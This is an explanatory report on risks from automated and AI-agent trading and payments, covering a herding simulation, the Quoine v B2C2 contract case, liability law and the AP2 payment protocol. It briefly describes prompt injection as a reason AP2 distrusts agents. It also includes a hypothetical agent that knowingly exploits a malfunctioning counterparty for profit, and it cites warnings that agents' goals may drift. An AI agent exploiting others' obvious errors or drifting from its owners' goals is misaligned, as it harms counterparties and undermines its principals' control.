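Emma could have read that rule before trading, but she could not have known whether the exchange would use it on her. Other problems that day came from faulty price data. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, valued some customers' collateral at prices from its own market, where a token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents but held up much better elsewhere. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers affected by the faulty prices and changed how it calculated the prices. Customers who lost winning positions under the ordinary loss-sharing rule generally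 had no claim to compensation.

### How sensible limits can make agents sell together

In 2010, firms' private safety limits made buyers withdraw at the same time. AI agents that manage savings could sell at the same time for a similar reason. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses returns based on 33 years of real share prices to simulate a market in which agents manage portfolios for many clients.

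In the simulation half the agents follow a volatility limit, which keeps the size of a client's usual gains and losses within a chosen range. The share of the normal stock holding that an agent keeps is

*share kept = min(1, limit ÷ estimated volatility)*.

Suppose a client sets a volatility limit of 12% a year. When estimated volatility is 12% or less, the agent keeps all the stocks. When the estimate rises to 16%, it keeps 12 ÷ 16, or three-quarters, and sells the rest. This is reasonable advice for one nervous saver, but other agents estimate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so they reach their limits at about the same time even if nobody coordinates them.

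Their selling can then push prices down and set off more selling. In a simplified version of the model, each round of selling causes a further fall equal to a fraction *κ* of the one before. An initial fall of *f* grows to

*f* + *κf* + *κ²f* + … = *f* ÷ (1 − *κ*).

If *κ* is 0.5, a 2% fall becomes 4%. If *κ* is 0.8, it becomes 10%, and at 1 or above the total fall has no limit. Kohli found a milder effect in the full simulation because each extra sale moved the price less than the one before. The agents' simultaneous response to the same rise in volatility was a bigger problem there than their responses to each other.

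Kohli measures the damage by the size of the worst 1% of five-day falls caused by the agents' own trading. With agents managing 5% of the market, this figure was 1.41%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused such falls to be about one and a half to two times as large as under a traditional automated adviser, which reviewed each client monthly, with different clients on different days.

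The remedies had very different effects:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large AI providers in place of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| More personalised advice | 3% to 6% larger |
| Strong random noise in each agent's market views | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving agents different risk limits and formulas | 52% smaller |
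| Capping agents' combined trading on heavy days | 27% to 59% smaller, depending on the cap |
| Different limits, slower trades and a cap together | 63% smaller |

The result for providers is surprising because agents built on the same AI model tend to have the same opinions. Kohli calculates that if one provider had 80.5% of the market, the leading provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, the opinions of any number of agents would be about as varied as those of two independent investors. But an agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions crowd agents into the same stocks, while shared risk limits make them leave the stock market.

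Having a variety of providers still limited the damage when one of them failed. In the simulation, false bad news that reached only the dominant provider's agents pushed the market down 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. A regulator would therefore need different remedies for a faulty AI model and for a sound rule that too many people use.

The best remedy also depended on the risk rule. Varying the limits worked much better when agents reacted to volatility, while slower trading worked better when they cut their holdings after a set loss, perhaps because clients with different portfolios already reached that loss at different times. Kohli found that combining the three successful remedies had no measurable cost to clients. With the other two in place, the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days.

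Applying the cap requires information that no single firm has, since each adviser knows only its own clients' trades. Kohli proposes that firms add up their trades in encrypted form and release only the total, with a little random noise to protect individual clients. With ten million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when it was not needed.

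All these results come from a fairly small simulation. It covers 20 large US stocks in daily steps, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. It also has no bargain hunters, who might buy when the agents sell, or might sell ahead of them and make matters worse. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points, but they did not deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022. The direction of the remedies' effects seems more reliable than the exact figures.

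Agents can also learn to withdraw money too readily without anyone giving them a risk limit. In May 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, described how a simple learning algorithm decides whether to withdraw from an investment fund. Staying invested sometimes leads to a total loss, while withdrawing brings a small but certain return. Each loss lowers the algorithm's estimate of the return from staying, so it learns to withdraw too often, which leaves all the investors worse off. Algorithms that collude on prices also end up acting alike, but they profit from it.

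### The Bank of England's position in 2026

The Bank of England has taken these risks increasingly seriously. Jonathan Hall is an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he warned that AI traders could make markets brittle and highly correlated. But in October 2025 he still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

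Members of Parliament accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already running simulations, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

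In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drifted from those their owners had set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

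Breeden doubted that firms could realistically keep "a human in the loop for all agent actions". She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed, but did not yet propose any particular rule. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough.

Some practitioners think autonomous traders are still a long way off, and current practice partly supports them. Breeden cited an industry review by the Financial Markets Standards Board as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she added that this could change quickly. The Bank's concern in 2026 is therefore what agents may do once firms let them trade, and there is no record yet of them causing a crash.

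Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*, 2026). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee found in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that agents had become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control them, both individually and in groups. The committee's summary links these developments mainly to cyberattacks and operational failures. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or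 deal with each other across institutions.

A market-wide kill switch would be easiest to build where trading already passes through a few exchanges. The Chicago exchange could pause the E-mini in 2010 because every E-mini trade ran on its system. Pausing a single US stock required a rule that bound all the exchanges, and the crypto exchanges of 2025 had no such rule. Shopping agents that deal directly with each other across thousands of websites would be even harder to stop, unless the payment companies they all use agreed to stop them.

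## Quoine v B2C2: who answers when two programs make a contract

US stock exchanges already had rules in 2010 for cancelling trades at absurd prices. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled 13 such trades in April 2017, even though its terms made completed trades irreversible. B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from the cancelled trades, sued. The case ended in the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020 (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*). The judges knew of no earlier dispute about mistake in a contract between two trading programs.

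### A password change and a fallback price

Quoine both ran its exchange and traded on it. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making there. A program called Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update Quoter. Quoter lost its outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the alert for this kind of failure was off.

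Over the next six days traders used up the old orders. Late on 19 April, three automatic rules combined:

1. Quoine's platform checked whether customers who had borrowed ether could afford to buy it back at the prices then on offer. With so few orders left, the software classed two borrowers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as unable to repay.
2. The platform closed their positions by placing orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price, however high that was.
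3. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. There were too few, so it used a fallback price that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code: 10 bitcoin for one ether.

The market price of one ether was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the buyers paid about 250 times the market price. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin, which was then worth more than $3 million. The platform did not check that the buyers had the money. It sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

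Boonen's software calculated prices in a chain of steps, which would fail if the first step had no price to work with. He therefore supplied an artificial fallback price, high enough to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in very strange conditions. He had tried a much higher figure and then 50 bitcoin before settling on 10. The trial judge considered this opportunistic but not sinister.

### Quoine reverses the trades

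At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". With strong encouragement from Pulsar, Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. It was technically able to do this, but its terms said that a filled order was irreversible, and the court held that this term bound Quoine as well as its customers.

Quoine relied on a risk statement it had put on its website a month earlier, which said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the statement had never become part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users it was changing the terms. The majority added that the statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered cases where the system produced a price the customer had not intended, and both programs had produced the orders they were built to produce.

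Quoine's main remaining argument was that the sales were invalid because the two borrowers, as buyers, had made a mistake. The sales were contracts between B2C2 and the borrowers, but the court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on the borrowers' mistake.

### What the programmer knew

One side's mistake does not usually cancel a contract, but it can if the other side knew about it. In a 2005 Singapore case, a website advertised S$3,854 laser printers for S$66, and the seller did not have to fill the orders because the buyers knew the price was wrong. Under the common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew it. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules meant to prevent unfair results, if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

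No person at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened, and a program does not know anything. B2C2 could have won on that ground alone, but then the law of mistake would not have applied to anyone using a trading program. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal avoided this result as follows.

The two sides had chosen to let programs trade for them, so a contract was formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though nobody knew its terms in advance. B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always led to the same output. Its behaviour could therefore be traced back to Boonen, who had written it, and what mattered was what he knew from the writing of the program until the contract. If he had learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to profit from it, that would have counted against B2C2.

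The court then had to decide whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of this. The majority answered no to both. He had thought such a trade unlikely, had not considered how Quoine treated its borrowers, and would have needed to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

Another reason the borrowers' mistake could not undo the sale was that it concerned the circumstances of the sale, not its terms. They had assumed that the platform would work properly. Four of the five judges therefore held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, which left it liable for damages. B2C2 had also won on this point at trial, in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

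One weakness of this test is that it can favour a programmer who gives little thought to what might happen. B2C2 benefited because Boonen had not worked out when his fallback price might apply. The court limited this by treating deliberate disregard of the obvious as actual knowledge, but ordinary lack of curiosity is much harder to penalise.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed with the majority that the contracts were not void under the common law. But he thought a court applying equity should consider what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. Because the trades were made at 250 times the market price, such a trader could only have concluded that something had broken.

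Boonen had reached that conclusion himself. He testified that he first suspected an error on the platform or in B2C2's system. When he found no obvious error in either, he thought something incredible must have happened in the market overnight. Lord Mance doubted that Boonen could have believed this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing like that had happened.

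Lord Mance objected mainly that the majority's test leaves out the state of the market at the time of the trade, which is usually the best evidence of a mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market sees the error at once. Under the majority's test, Boonen would have needed either to foresee the events of that night or to believe that every possible sale at his fallback price would be a mistake. Almost no programmer could meet either condition. Lord Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," and that using one should not mean accepting whatever it does when it has obviously malfunctioned.

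He also answered two objections. Quoine was careless, but so are most people who make mistakes, and a mouse could have caused the same failure by chewing through a cable. Better terms would also have solved the problem, but the law of mistake exists largely for people who did not write them.

The majority answered that the parties had agreed to trade without a last look at the price, and that a court should not add one afterwards. This approach makes contracts predictable. Lord Mance's test would probably have given the fairer result here, but it would be harder to apply to a price only three times too high. The US exchanges had to set a threshold of this kind in 2010, and they chose 60% after the trades had taken place.

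Reversing a sale also depends on acting quickly. Lord Mance preferred equity partly because a judge can refuse to undo a sale if innocent third parties would suffer. B2C2's program had resold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted. Nobody argued that this prevented a reversal, but the remedy could be useless if a program resold faster or the error was discovered later.

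### When nobody chose the price

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs because its reasoning depends on tracing what a program did back to what a person told it to do. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

Suppose B2C2 had instead used an AI agent with no fallback price and only the instruction to sell ether profitably. The agent sees almost no other sellers and asks for 10 bitcoin. Its working notes, which nobody reads until the morning, contain the line "the buyer's system seems to be broken".

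This version has no clear programmer. The model's developer trained a general system and may never have heard of Quoine. The firm that built the agent wrote general instructions about trading, and B2C2's staff set the goal. None of them chose the price or knew of the fault. If a court applied the majority's test literally, the sale would stand, even though a written note identified the mistake.

A court could avoid this in at least two ways. The majority said a programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind, not its details. So if tests had shown that the agent often exploited malfunctioning counterparties, and B2C2 used it anyway, a judge might decide that B2C2 had the necessary knowledge. Alternatively, a judge could treat the agent's notes as B2C2's own knowledge, much as the law often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. That would mean abandoning the idea that programs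 know nothing, and the notes might not be a reliable account of why the agent chose the price. Lord Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have made of the sale, not on what anyone had in mind beforehand.

The court's definition of "deterministic" also combines two ideas. One is that the same input always gives the same output, and the other is that the program does only what its programmer specified. Both are true of Boonen's code, but they may not both be true of a language model. A developer can make a model's answers largely repeatable by setting it to pick the most probable next word every time, but nobody has chosen those answers. The second idea is the one that matters for tracing knowledge.

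### The law in December 2026

No appeal court seems to have applied the *Quoine* test to an AI agent yet. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the easier question of whose act it is when an agent makes a contract.

The most detailed answer is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can copy into their own law. The UN's trade law commission adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The drafters considered adding a rule on whose knowledge counts, but decided to leave this to judges. The article also does not settle liability or affect a user's claims against the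 system's supplier.

Article 8, which is optional, comes close to Lord Mance's position. Under it, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, this. The rule might have helped Pulsar, but it applies only "unless otherwise agreed", and B2C2 could have argued that Quoine's irreversibility clause was such an agreement.

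A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for this one, so it lists no enactments, though a country may have enacted it without appearing there. In a note of 15 May, UNCITRAL staff (2026) outlined a plan to combine the model law with five older texts on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another model law, intended to help Commonwealth countries catch up with the newer UN texts. Businesses could also put their own rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute has not approved them.

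US law settled much earlier that two programs can form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to do so even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. According to its official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, which is close to the reasoning in *Quoine*. US law generally treats an electronic agent as a tool, not a legal agent, so the rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows does not readily apply.

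The act lets a person undo some slips made when dealing with a program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10. This does not help when both sides use programs. The general US law of mistake may be more useful, because it covers mistakes about basic assumptions as well as terms. It can also release the mistaken side if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, even if the other side did not know about the mistake. Pulsar might have had a better chance under that law, unless the court decided that the exchange's terms had put the risk on its users.

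Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive requires makers of defective products to pay for certain kinds of damage, even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software, and judges may presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, while older products remain under the 1985 rules.

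But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If an agent wipes a family's photographs, for example, its maker may have to pay for recovering them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a family whose agent spends their savings on overpriced ether must rely on national contract or negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in some of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

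### One bad order and five parties

Frank, a self-employed builder in the EU, tells a purchasing agent to buy 200 boxes of tiles for no more than €10,000. A box of ten usually costs €40. A software company supplies the agent, which runs on another company's AI model.

The agent finds tiles on an online marketplace at €40 and orders 200. The full listing says the price is for a single tile, but a recent update has stopped the marketplace from passing this detail to buyers' agents. The seller's agent has been testing prices and has found that tiles still sell at €40 each. Frank pays €8,000 for 200 tiles worth €800 and loses €7,200. EU law usually lets consumers return online purchases within 14 days, but Frank bought the tiles for his business.

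| Party | Frank's argument | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, whose agent set the price | The seller profited from an obvious mistake | No person there knew of the mistake or designed the agent to exploit it |
| Marketplace | Its update hid the unit | Its terms exclude liability for trading losses |
| Software company that deployed the agent | The agent should have checked the unit | The agent kept to Frank's limit, and the company promised no particular result |
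| Model developer | The model guesses missing details instead of asking | It has no contract with Frank, his loss is purely financial, and negligence law often excludes such losses |
| Frank, the user | He never agreed to pay €40 a tile | The law treats his agent's order as his own |

Any of these claims might succeed. Some national courts strike out unfair exclusion clauses even between businesses, and Frank would have a good case against the seller under Lord Mance's test or Article 8. He could also dispute the payment with his card company, or argue that somebody had a duty to supervise one of the agents. But if every claim fails, Frank bears the whole loss by default.

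The complete logs include the missing detail, the seller's price experiments and the exact time of the order, so nobody disputes what happened. But Frank also needs a defendant who knew of the mistake or owed him a duty to prevent it, and a kind of loss that the law compensates. More detailed logs would not provide either. Even if he has a good claim, proving it against several companies could easily cost more than €7,200.

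The marketplace could avoid much of this with a rule allowing either side to cancel, within a day, any sale at more than five times the usual price. Quoine could have adopted a similar rule by putting it in its terms and telling its users. But software can apply such a rule only if it has a reliable figure for the usual price, and on Quoine's exchange, the program that collected prices from elsewhere was the one that failed.

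## Signed payment permissions for AI agents

Frank's purchasing agent kept to the only limit he had set, €10,000, and still bought tiles at ten times the usual price. Payment companies are now building systems in which a customer signs a more detailed permission before the agent spends anything, so that shops and banks can check each purchase against it. In September 2025, Google launched one of these, a set of published technical rules called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase.

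AP2 relies on digital signatures, which are codes that software computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed since it was signed.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Grace asks a shopping agent for two concert tickets for under $400 and stays at her phone to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, a typical card purchase goes like this:

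1. The agent fills a basket at a ticket seller. The seller signs the basket, which commits it to supplying those tickets at that price.
2. The agent drafts two permissions, which AP2 calls mandates. The checkout mandate covers what Grace is buying and contains the seller's signed basket. The payment mandate names the seller, the exact amount and the card.
3. An approval screen shows Grace both mandates. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the software behind the screen signs them.
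4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds Grace's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks it and returns a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The agent gives the seller the token and the checkout mandate. The seller compares the mandate with the basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket.
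6. Grace's card issuer approves the payment, and the money moves through the ordinary card system. The seller and the processor each sign a receipt.

Both mandates include the same short code, computed from the seller's signed basket. If a thief attached Grace's payment mandate to a different basket, the codes would not match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how an online checkout carries the two permissions, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. The split also gives Grace some privacy, because her wallet does not need to receive information about which band she likes.

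The approval screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. AP2's designers therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code for all checks by the wallet, the seller and the processor. These checks are automatic rules meant to work even if the agent is untrustworthy, but they do not cover everything AP2 depends on. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, points out that it relies on two other protocols, one for messages between agents and one for access to tools, and that weaknesses in either can spread into AP2.

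### When the user is away

Version 0.2 added purchases that an agent completes while the user is absent, as The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports. For these purchases, Grace approves a set of limits, called an open mandate. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it fills in the specific basket and payment, then signs the result, called a closed mandate, with its own key. The open mandate names that key, so no other agent can use it.

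| | Grace is present | Grace is away |
|---|---|---|
| What Grace approves | The finished basket and exact payment | Limits on the basket and payment |
| Who signs the final mandates | Grace, through the approval screen | The agent |
| What the seller checks | Grace's approval and the basket | Grace's limits, the agent's signature and whether the basket meets the limits |

A checkout mandate can limit the sellers and list the acceptable items and quantities. A payment mandate can limit the payee, the card or account, the size, frequency and dates of payments, and their total. Developers can also define their own limits, but software that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed. The seller can then ask Grace to approve the basket herself. It can also do this if it isn't sure an item fits her request.

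In one version of AP2, Grace signs her approval with a digital credential from a trusted issuer. In another, the company that provides the agent shows her the approval screen and then signs on her behalf. The seller then has only that company's claim that she agreed, which is weak evidence if Grace and the company later disagree about it.

The documentation is also inconsistent about the limit on a single payment. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one example sets it at 100.50. Software that mistook dollars for cents would get the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

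### Two tickets for the wrong night

The band plays on Thursday, Friday and Saturday. Before she goes out, Grace approves an open mandate that lists tickets for all three nights and limits the payment to $399.99. The agent spends $360 on two non-refundable tickets for Thursday, but Grace works on Thursdays.

The purchase passes every check. If Grace disputes it, the signed records can show which limits she approved, what the seller offered, which basket the agent accepted and how much it paid. But they don't include her work schedule or the agent's reasons, so they can't show whether Thursday was a good choice.

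The records may not contain everything Grace asked for, because AP2's designers want to keep users' conversations with their agents private. If she had typed "not Thursday" and the agent had left this out of the mandate, the signed permission would still have covered Thursday. She could have caught the omission only on the approval screen.

AP2's date limit would not have helped, because it applies to the day of the payment, not the day of the concert. Grace could have approved only the product codes for Friday and Saturday, and the seller's software would then have rejected the Thursday tickets. This works when the tickets are already on sale and the customer knows which ones are acceptable. AP2's documentation gives a harder example, a request to buy two tickets "close to the main stage" as soon as they become available. None of the standard limits covers distance from a stage, so somebody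 has to decide in advance which seats count or leave that decision to the agent.

A signature proves that somebody approved a text, but the text may not be what they wanted. AP2's documentation therefore goes too far when it presents signed proof of intent as the answer to agents that misread requests or invent product details. Its security section makes a more modest claim, that an agent may choose badly but the limits cap the damage. This protection is still valuable. Grace can lose at most $399.99, whereas Quoine's platform bought ether for Pulsar at whatever price was on offer.

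### Forty agents with $50 each

Henry, who runs a design firm, gives each of forty agents its own mandate to spend up to $50 on stock photographs. He expects only a few to need it. All forty spend the full amount, so the bill is $2,000, although no agent has exceeded its limit.

AP2 includes a budget limit, but it counts only the spending under one mandate. If an agent has already spent *s* and wants to spend a further *a*, the check is

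*s* + *a* ≤ 50.

Forty mandates have forty separate values of *s*. If Henry wants the whole firm to spend no more than $500, something must also keep a running total *S* for all the agents and check that

*S* + *a* ≤ 500.

The software must add each approved amount to *S* before it considers the next request, much as The DAO's contract should have updated Clara's balance before paying her. Suppose the agents have spent $460 and two of them each ask for $40 at the same time. If the software checks both requests before recording either, both pass and the total reaches $540.

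If all forty agents pay through one wallet or card, the company that provides it has the information to keep this total. If they use several, Henry may be the only person who can add up the payments. A simpler solution is to put $500 in a prepaid account that all the agents share, provided the account cannot be overdrawn.

Hanah-Marie Darley, a co-founder of Geordie AI, makes a broader version of this point in Electronic Payments International. She argues that every step an agent takes may be authorised and the sequence may still produce a result nobody intended. AP2's current specification also does not define how one agent could pass part of its permission to another, so a main agent that hires thirty-nine helpers would need some other way to divide its budget.

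A single agent can cause a similar problem by using one mandate for two baskets at once. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait for a signed rejection of the first basket before it tries another. Wallets and payment processors may block duplicates as well, but they don't have to.

### Other systems for agent payments

The card networks are building systems that overlap with AP2. One is Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and which is compatible with AP2. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has drafted a wider framework for agent payments by card. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a proposed service that would let the companies involved in a payment register and look up what the consumer had authorised. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and flag their payments. *Ant International, Visa,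 Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three companies want their separate protocols to work together.

The x402 standard handles only the payment. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent signs a transfer of digital dollars, and a company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain. The signature covers the transfer, not a list of acceptable goods. A developer can use AP2 for the permission and x402 for the payment, as a sample in AP2's documentation does.

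ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), x402 helps an agent pay, while ERC-8004 helps the other party decide whether to trust that agent. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects reviews from its clients, and a third is meant to record independent checks of its work.

### What is in use in 2026

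The card schemes handle real purchases, but there is little public information on how many. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he cites Mastercard's Agent Pay, which supports travel and retail purchases, and Visa data showing that agent payments moved from pilots to real deployment within a year, but he gives no transaction counts for either. Consumers seem wary of letting agents pay. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

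AP2 appears to be at an earlier stage. Its sample agents use mock payment companies, and according to its documentation, the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when users start delegating purchases.

The public record for x402 is much more detailed, though Ling and colleagues could not count most of the payments as independent trade. They also found that the main catalogue advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base in June 2026, but these led to only 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 still responded with a request for payment.

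The ERC-8004 registries have the same gap between registration and use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers three blockchains from the standard's launch on 29 January until 13 May 2026. People had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one live service. The registry for independent checks was not yet running.

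The reviews were even less reliable. The rules bar owners from reviewing their own agents, but the software can check only the wallet address, and a person can open as many wallets as they like. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. An owner can also transfer an agent's identity to someone else, so a previous owner may have earned the agent's good record.

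These results weaken the more ambitious proposal in *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) to give agents identities and wallets that do not depend on any human. Xu accepts that nobody can sue an agent or meaningfully fine it, and suggests that agents could pledge their reputations as collateral for loans. But a lender would gain little from damaging a reputation that the borrower could replace for a few cents. AP2 instead traces each purchase back to a person's approval.

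### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence for a dispute but does not decide who wins. For a card payment, the card network judges the dispute under its own rules. These usually let customers recover money on particular grounds, such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that do not match their description. Several things could go wrong with Grace's tickets:

| Problem | What the signed records can show | Who probably bears the loss |
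|---|---|---|
| The seller sends tickets for another concert | What the seller agreed to supply | The seller |
| The agent pays $450 despite Grace's limit | The limit and the payment that broke it | A company that should have rejected the payment |
| A thief tricks the agent's provider into signing for Grace | A valid signature, but no proof that Grace agreed | The card issuer, the seller or the provider, depending on the network's rules |
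| The agent buys Thursday tickets within the limits | A purchase that Grace's permission covered | Grace |

US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but this limit is unlikely to help Grace with the Thursday tickets, because she authorised the agent to buy them. The tickets arrived and matched their description, so the usual grounds for a dispute do not apply either. She could ask the seller for a goodwill refund or try to claim against the agent's provider under the general law that Frank would have to use.

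Signed permissions may therefore move some losses from sellers to customers. A seller who now has trouble proving that a customer ordered something would have a signed mandate to show the card network. This is fair when a customer falsely denies an order, but less fair when the customer tapped "approve" on a long list of limits that an agent had drafted badly.

Buyers who use x402 have even less protection. A facilitator passes the money to the seller and never returns it, so a buyer who receives nothing gets a refund only if the seller is willing to give one.

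### Who writes the rules

Google wrote the first versions of AP2 and published them for anyone to read and comment on. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. The alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group responsible. The group's work is open to the alliance's members (FIDO Alliance, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*).

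The big card networks also own EMVCo, which has asked for public comments on its draft framework. The networks already know how to run payment systems and settle disputes, and a standard they ignored would be of little use in shops. But they also write the rules for who pays when an agent makes a mistake, and ordinary cardholders like Grace have no vote on those rules or on the framework.

AP2 handles technical changes sensibly by giving each mandate a version number. An incompatible new version must use a different number, so software should not apply new rules to an old permission by accident. Card networks can still change how they treat the same signed evidence in a dispute without any change to AP2.

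### Should governments supply the infrastructure?

Payment permissions, agent registries and similar shared systems are often called agent infrastructure. Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of this infrastructure, because people prefer agents they can control. A company that offers spending limits and an undo button should attract more customers.

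Chan sees two weaknesses in this argument. Companies might set default spending limits too high or make the undo button hard to find, which is one reason to have consumer protection agencies test agents. Companies also have less reason to guard against harm to the whole economy, since few customers choose an agent on that basis. Chan thinks the case for government involvement is stronger for protections against this kind of harm. The SEC, for example, standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 stock market crash.

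The history of payment cards suggests that private companies can also be slow to protect their customers. In a World Economic Forum article, Shikiar writes that the US card industry replaced magnetic stripes with chips years after other countries did, and that US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014, before the switch. He wants governments, standards bodies and companies to develop the rules for agents together. Chan would begin with monitoring and regulate only if problems appear, partly because governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems and people may fear surveillance.

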